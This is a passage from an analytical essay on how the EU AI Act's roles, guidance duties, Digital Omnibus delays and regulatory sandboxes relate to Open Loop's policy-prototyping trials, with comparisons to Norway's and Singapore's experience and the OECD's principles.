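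The Act's definitions of roles changed less. Participants had found the word "user" confusing, because it could mean either the doctor who operates a system or the patient it assesses. The final Act calls the organisation that uses the system a "deployer". *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (Fabiano, 2025) lists six kinds of actor in it: providers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers, distributors and product manufacturers. Andrade and Zarra had suggested defining when a provider and a user who build a system together become "co-providers", and Open Loop published a separate report in April 2023 proposing an alternative set of roles. The Act has no category of co-provider, but Article 25 addresses part of the problem. It requires providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and help the supplier will give, with an exemption for most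 free and open-source tools. Here too, a committee of the Parliament had already proposed clearer responsibilities by the time the trial report came out.

The Act's text matches the request for guidance more closely than any other request. Article 96 requires the Commission to publish guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements, and Article 11 provides for a simpler documentation form for small companies. Many others wanted guidance, so this match too is weak evidence of Open Loop's influence. Open Loop did have access to the people writing the law. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members of Parliament leading work on the Act, gave the opening speech at the programme's launch event, and Eva Maydell, who was handling the Act for another committee, was among the partners and observers. Both could easily have heard the results, but it is unknown whether they acted on them.

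### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. The European standards bodies were also late with the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow.

The high-risk duties were due to begin taking effect in August 2026. In November 2025, four months after insisting on the deadlines, the Commission proposed to move them. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment software. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, it postponed them by a year, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

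The postponement was not evidence-based regulation, because the high-risk duties had not yet applied to anyone and so had no effects to observe. The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment of its proposal either. It presented the change as a way to simplify EU rules and help European companies compete, a political aim that can be pursued without trial evidence.

As evidence for a delay, the Commission pointed to missing standards and guidance, and to member states that had not yet appointed the authorities meant to enforce the Act. Open Loop treats problems with feasibility as a reason to revise a rule, and by that test there were grounds for a delay. But this evidence shows only that the EU was not ready to apply the duties, not that the duties were wrong. Postponing them also meant waiting longer to find out whether they were.

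*Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a more demanding model, in which authorities, companies and the people affected would apply the Act's measures and learn from the results together. It argues that rapid learning is needed because technology is changing fast and there is uncertainty about enforcing the Act. The EU could have come closer to this model by having a few companies apply the duties early under supervision while everyone else waited, with outsiders tracking the effects on job applicants or patients.

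The Omnibus does respond to one observed and already widespread harm by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. But lawmakers were reacting to a gap in the Act rather than to the results of a rule they had tried.

The delay also supports one of the trials' findings. In January 2021, before there was a draft Act, Andrade and Kontschieder advised lawmakers to publish detailed guidance together with any law on AI risk, because half the companies doubted they could comply from the legal text alone. The EU adopted the law before much of the guidance was ready, and partly for that reason had to postpone the law's main duties.

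## Regulatory sandboxes, the OECD and international AI governance

A policy prototype tests a rule, while a regulatory sandbox mainly tests a product under the rule. If something goes wrong in a sandbox, the company usually changes the product. The regulator may decide that the rule was at fault, but someone then has to report that finding to the lawmakers who can change it. Andrade's argument depends on this last step because it gives lawmakers the evidence they need to revise the rule.

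### What companies wanted from a sandbox

The 2022 Open Loop trial ended with an optional activity on the sandboxes in the draft AI Act. Andrade and Zarra asked participants whether they would consider joining one, and what they would need from it to be able to innovate. Almost all were willing to join, which is unsurprising because the activity was for people interested in sandboxes. Their main reason was the chance to test their systems in real or near-real conditions. Some also wanted to work with regulators and make sure they were complying.

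Andrade and Zarra draw a good argument for sandboxes from these answers. The draft required companies to assess a system's risks before putting it on the market, but some risks show up only when people use the system. Small-scale real-life testing would let companies find those risks before release.

Some participants also thought that sandboxes could improve the law. The Newsroom, a Portuguese company that had already taken part in a sandbox, wrote that they could reveal a policy's unintended consequences. The Italian company MLcube agreed that a sandbox might help settle the final rules, but did not think this was its central purpose. Andrade and Zarra considered this function important and noted that the draft left it out. They pointed to an amendment, presented by Dragoş Tudorache, under which sandboxes would "allow and facilitate the testing of possible adaptations" of AI rules. That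 would have brought sandboxes much closer to policy prototyping. But the amendment gave only two purposes for such adaptations, more innovation and lower compliance costs, so it encouraged testing looser rules rather than stricter ones.

Participants said a sandbox needs four things: collaboration, transparency, guidance with legal certainty, and protection from enforcement. Some worried that a badly run sandbox could harm individuals and society, but the four do not include safeguards for the people on whom companies test their systems. This is partly because the question asked companies what they needed to innovate.

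Open Loop published a separate report on sandboxes in April 2023. Open Loop's summary of the programme lists no authors for the report, so its conclusions should not be credited to Andrade. According to the summary, the report covered the goals of AI sandboxes and the conditions for reaching them, and emphasised clear goals, technical expertise and transparency.

### What the Act gives them

Article 57 of the final Act requires every EU country to set up at least one AI sandbox or join a shared one. According to FARI, a Brussels research institute, any company that meets the selection criteria may enter if it is a provider or plans to become one. The company and the authority first agree on a plan for the work. Entry is free for small companies and start-ups. The Commission's draft of the detailed rules, published in December 2025, would admit only systems that are not yet on the market,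 according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*.

| What participants wanted in 2022 | What the final Act provides |
|---|---|
| Collaboration with regulators and other companies | Guidance, supervision and support from the national authority |
| Transparency about everyone's intentions | Annual public reports from authorities; a company's own exit report becomes public only if the company and the authority both agree |
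| Guidance and legal certainty, including, for one company, binding rulings in advance | An exit report that supervisors must take into account, but no presumption that the product complies |
| Protection from enforcement | No fines under the Act while the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith; full liability for damage to others |

The protection from fines covers other laws only if the authorities responsible for those laws helped to supervise the project and gave guidance. Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) write in *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* that companies fear a sandbox will not shield them from penalties under, for example, the EU's rules on medical devices. These limits are useful to the public. A company that harms someone during a test still has to pay for the damage, and the authority can stop the test if a serious risk cannot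 be reduced.

The final Act omits Parliament's clause on testing adaptations of the rules. Article 57 instead lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the aims of sandboxes, alongside legal certainty, the exchange of good practice, innovation and faster access to the market. National authorities must report each year to the AI Office on results, incidents and lessons, and where relevant they must recommend revisions to the Act. These reports can provide the evidence Andrade wants lawmakers to use, but the Commission only has to take them into account "where appropriate".

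Ruschemeier (2025), in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes*, thinks the emphasis moved towards market access during the negotiations. She points to Article 60, which lets companies test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox. Real-world testing was the main thing Open Loop's participants had hoped to get from a sandbox, so fewer of them may join one if they can test elsewhere. Nathan Genicot and Thiago Guimaraes Moraes, whose work Ruschemeier summarises, argue that testing outside a sandbox does little for regulatory learning and is more of a last step before a product goes on sale.

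Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe the steps needed for evidence from a sandbox to change regulation. Companies produce the evidence, national authorities and EU bodies combine it, and the Commission acts on it. One company's experience is not enough to prompt a change, and the technical means to collect comparable results from many companies are often missing. They propose standard technical environments that would measure properties such as accuracy and bias reproducibly. That would help, but there are also legal obstacles. The Commission can read a company's exit report only if the company agrees. To change the Act itself, rather than just the detailed rules under it, the Commission needs the approval of Parliament and the member states.

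### One working sandbox

The Act gave countries until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. In August 2025 the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern found that only Spain had one running. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans, according to Marcelin's European Parliament briefing, *AI regulatory sandboxes*. The Regulatory Review reported that still only one of the 27 countries had a working sandbox in May 2026. Others may have opened since then. Germany has had a pilot project to simulate a sandbox and has taken part in EUSAiR, a European pilot scheme, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

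The Digital Omnibus deal that Parliament and the member states reached in May 2026 gives countries until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes. According to CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission's proposal also included an EU-level sandbox, which the AI Office would run from 2028. It would be open to AI systems that the Office supervises.

The new dates leave little time to learn from sandboxes before the law applies. The postponed duties for listed high-risk uses start in December 2027, four months after the new deadline for opening sandboxes. If a country opens its sandbox on the day of the deadline, a six-month project there will finish after the duties begin. The original timetable was worse, since it set the same date for both.

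Spain started earlier. Its sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and by December of that year the Spanish authority had used the experience to publish guidelines on complying with the Act. This is the best example so far of an AI Act sandbox doing what Andrade wants from a trial. The guidelines came out well before the duties applied, and they met a need that companies had expressed in both of Open Loop's European trials. However, Spain improved only the guidance, not the law, and it is too early to know whether companies that follow the guidelines will build safer systems.

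The Commission also wants more sandboxes in other fields. On 9 September 2026 it proposed a Council Recommendation with common principles for them. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) interprets this non-binding text as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The Recommendation would cover areas where EU law does not yet provide for sandboxes, according to Europalov, a Norwegian website on EU law, and one of its aims is to show authorities where rules may need review.

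### Do sandboxes lead to better rules?

The British financial regulator opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, giving financial technology companies temporary relief from some of their obligations. More than 70 jurisdictions have since copied the model. Its supporters often cite a study which found that companies in the British sandbox raised significantly more capital after entering than comparable companies outside it.

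This is evidence that sandboxes help the companies that get in, but not that regulators wrote better rules afterwards or that customers were any safer. Investors may simply treat admission as a sign of official approval, and critics cited by The Regulatory Review worry that sandboxes make products look legitimate in this way without dealing with wider risks. Armando Guio Español and Pascal Koenig, in work that Ruschemeier summarises, find that people have mostly judged sandboxes by innovation and market access. Guio Español and Koenig would rather use sandboxes to help policymakers understand the technology and to evaluate the rules as well as the products.

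The best evidence on what regulators learn comes from Norway, whose data protection authority completed 16 sandbox projects between 2021 and the end of 2024. Paul and Åm (2025), in *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*, studied the project reports and interviewed three of the authority's officials. The officials said they had learned a great deal about how organisations use AI and what vague data protection rules mean in practice. They hoped this would improve their inspections, but gave no example where it had. They were also describing their own programme, so they are likely to see it favourably.

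Some sandbox projects led to proposals for changing the law. The Norwegian welfare agency wanted to use people's data to develop a tool for managing sick leave. The data protection authority concluded that the agency lacked a sufficient legal basis and recommended creating one. In another project, on software that tracks how pupils learn, it advised the developers to use a pending amendment of the Education Act to obtain the missing legal basis. In both cases the regulator was looking for ways to permit something hindered by the law it enforces. Parliament might have good reasons to permit it. But because developers bring the projects to a sandbox, it will tend to uncover rules that obstruct developers and is less likely to uncover gaps in the law that leave pupils or patients unprotected.

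The Norwegian authority, however, told a police college that there was no sufficient legal basis for training a system on live chats to detect the grooming of children. A university gave 15 staff Microsoft's Copilot assistant and found, among other problems, that Copilot would take in health information from students' emails. The university decided not to deploy it fully.

Norway's sandbox exempts no participants from the law and requires them to accept a public report. The interviewed officials doubted that regulators would learn as much from a sandbox with exemptions. Allen (2025), an American law professor who reviewed ten years of sandboxes, warns against rushing into sandboxes that roll back legal protections to help AI thrive. The AI Act does not suspend the law either, but Paul and Åm cite Genicot's concern that letting companies test high-risk systems on real people without strict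 enforcement comes close to an exemption in practice.

Staff time is a more ordinary problem, and probably a bigger one. Each Norwegian project takes about half of a manager's time and normally involves two other specialists. In 2023 the whole authority had 68 employees and received more than 4,200 new cases. One official described having to give up enforcement work to run the sandbox. Nobody was available to follow up on finished projects, and the recommendation on sick leave had led to no visible change when Paul and Åm wrote. This is a serious weakness for Andrade's proposal, which relies on someone acting on the evidence after the trial ends.

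Scarce resources also make capture more likely, since a regulator that lacks expertise has to rely on the companies it supervises. Lucas Costa dos Anjos and Pablo Leurquin see this danger in the Brazilian central bank's sandbox, where private companies take most of the initiative. Marcelin warns that some EU countries may fund their authorities better than others, and that companies could then choose the least demanding sandbox. Antonella Zarra, Andrade's co-author on the 2022 trial, later wrote her own analysis of the Act's sandboxes. According to Ruschemeier, Zarra thinks they could correct some failures of markets and regulators, but only if they avoid capture, take AI's risks seriously and don't turn into "innovation theatre".

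Ruschemeier would keep the major technology companies out of sandboxes. This would save places for smaller companies and remove the participants with the most power over a regulator, but regulators would learn less about the systems most people use. A better compromise might be to admit large companies only if they pay the full cost of supervision and publish the results.

### The OECD

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Its AI Principles, which governments adopted in 2019 and updated in 2024, are not binding, but many governments draw on them. The principles recommend that governments consider experimentation in controlled environments where AI systems can be tested and scaled up. They separately recommend that governments review and adapt their rules for AI. They support sandboxes more directly than policy prototyping, because they do not recommend that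 companies try out draft rules.

The OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* (2023) takes a similar approach. It describes sandboxes as schemes in which authorities and firms test products that challenge existing law, with the firms exempted from particular provisions. It reports that sandboxes have increased venture capital investment in financial start-ups. It also advises governments to build expertise in AI, bring different disciplines together, set thorough criteria for admitting firms and assessing trials, and consider the effects on competition.

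This definition does not fit the sandboxes in Norway or under the AI Act, which offer no waiver. Part of the financial start-ups' success may have come from the waivers, in which case Europe should expect smaller gains. The definition does not fit Open Loop's trials either, since they suspend no law. The OECD's conclusions about sandboxes therefore only weakly support Open Loop's method.

On the available record, Andrade played a modest part in this work. He belongs to the OECD's expert network and contributes to its AI blog, but neither role is evidence that he wrote or influenced the Principles or the 2023 report. His statement in favour of sandboxes appeared on the Datasphere Initiative's website, not in an OECD publication.

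The evidence of contact in the other direction is better. Karine Perset, who headed the OECD's AI unit, spoke on a panel at the launch of Open Loop's AI Act trial. Andrade and Zarra list her and an OECD policy analyst, Andras Hlacs, among the trial's partners and observers. The OECD therefore knew about the method, but being listed did not amount to endorsing it. The list also includes Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, who later co-wrote *Competing Legal Futures*, which warns of the dangers of co-regulation.

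### Singapore, and whether results travel

Open Loop's clearest example of a government letting companies test its guidance is the trial in Singapore. The trial ran from April 2020 to March 2021 with 12 companies from the Asia-Pacific region, according to Open Loop's *AI Transparency & Explainability through Policy Prototyping*. Open Loop and the two Singaporean authorities based the prototype on the country's voluntary framework and the accompanying self-assessment guide, and the companies applied the prototype in their own operations.

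Open Loop's main recommendations were to estimate the value and cost of explanations to a company, link the guidance to training and certification, and adapt it to each company's circumstances. It also recommended more policy experiments and more collaboration between government and business. Those may be good ideas, but they are also what Open Loop offers, and a trial without a comparison group can't show that experiments work better than ordinary consultation. Open Loop published the report in July 2022, 16 months after the trial ended, which is slow for a method meant to keep up with technology. The report's summary does not mention any change that Singapore made as a result.

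Some findings from a trial like this probably hold in other countries. If engineers in Singapore can't tell how much of a model they should explain, engineers in Spain may have the same difficulty with similar wording. Findings about cost and willingness are harder to transfer. A company can drop a voluntary framework when it becomes expensive, so its answers are weak evidence of how it would behave under the AI Act, where it could be fined. Institutions also matter. Norwegian officials think their country's trust in the public sector helps participants speak openly, and most of their projects involved public bodies. A regulator dealing with private companies that expect to end up in court may hear much less.

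Open Loop ran trials on transparency and explainability in Singapore and Mexico. In Singapore it started from the government's existing framework, while in Mexico it developed a new one with local partners. If the companies' answers differed, it would be hard to know whether the country or the text was the reason. Open Loop could have tested how well results from one country apply in another by giving companies in both the same text.
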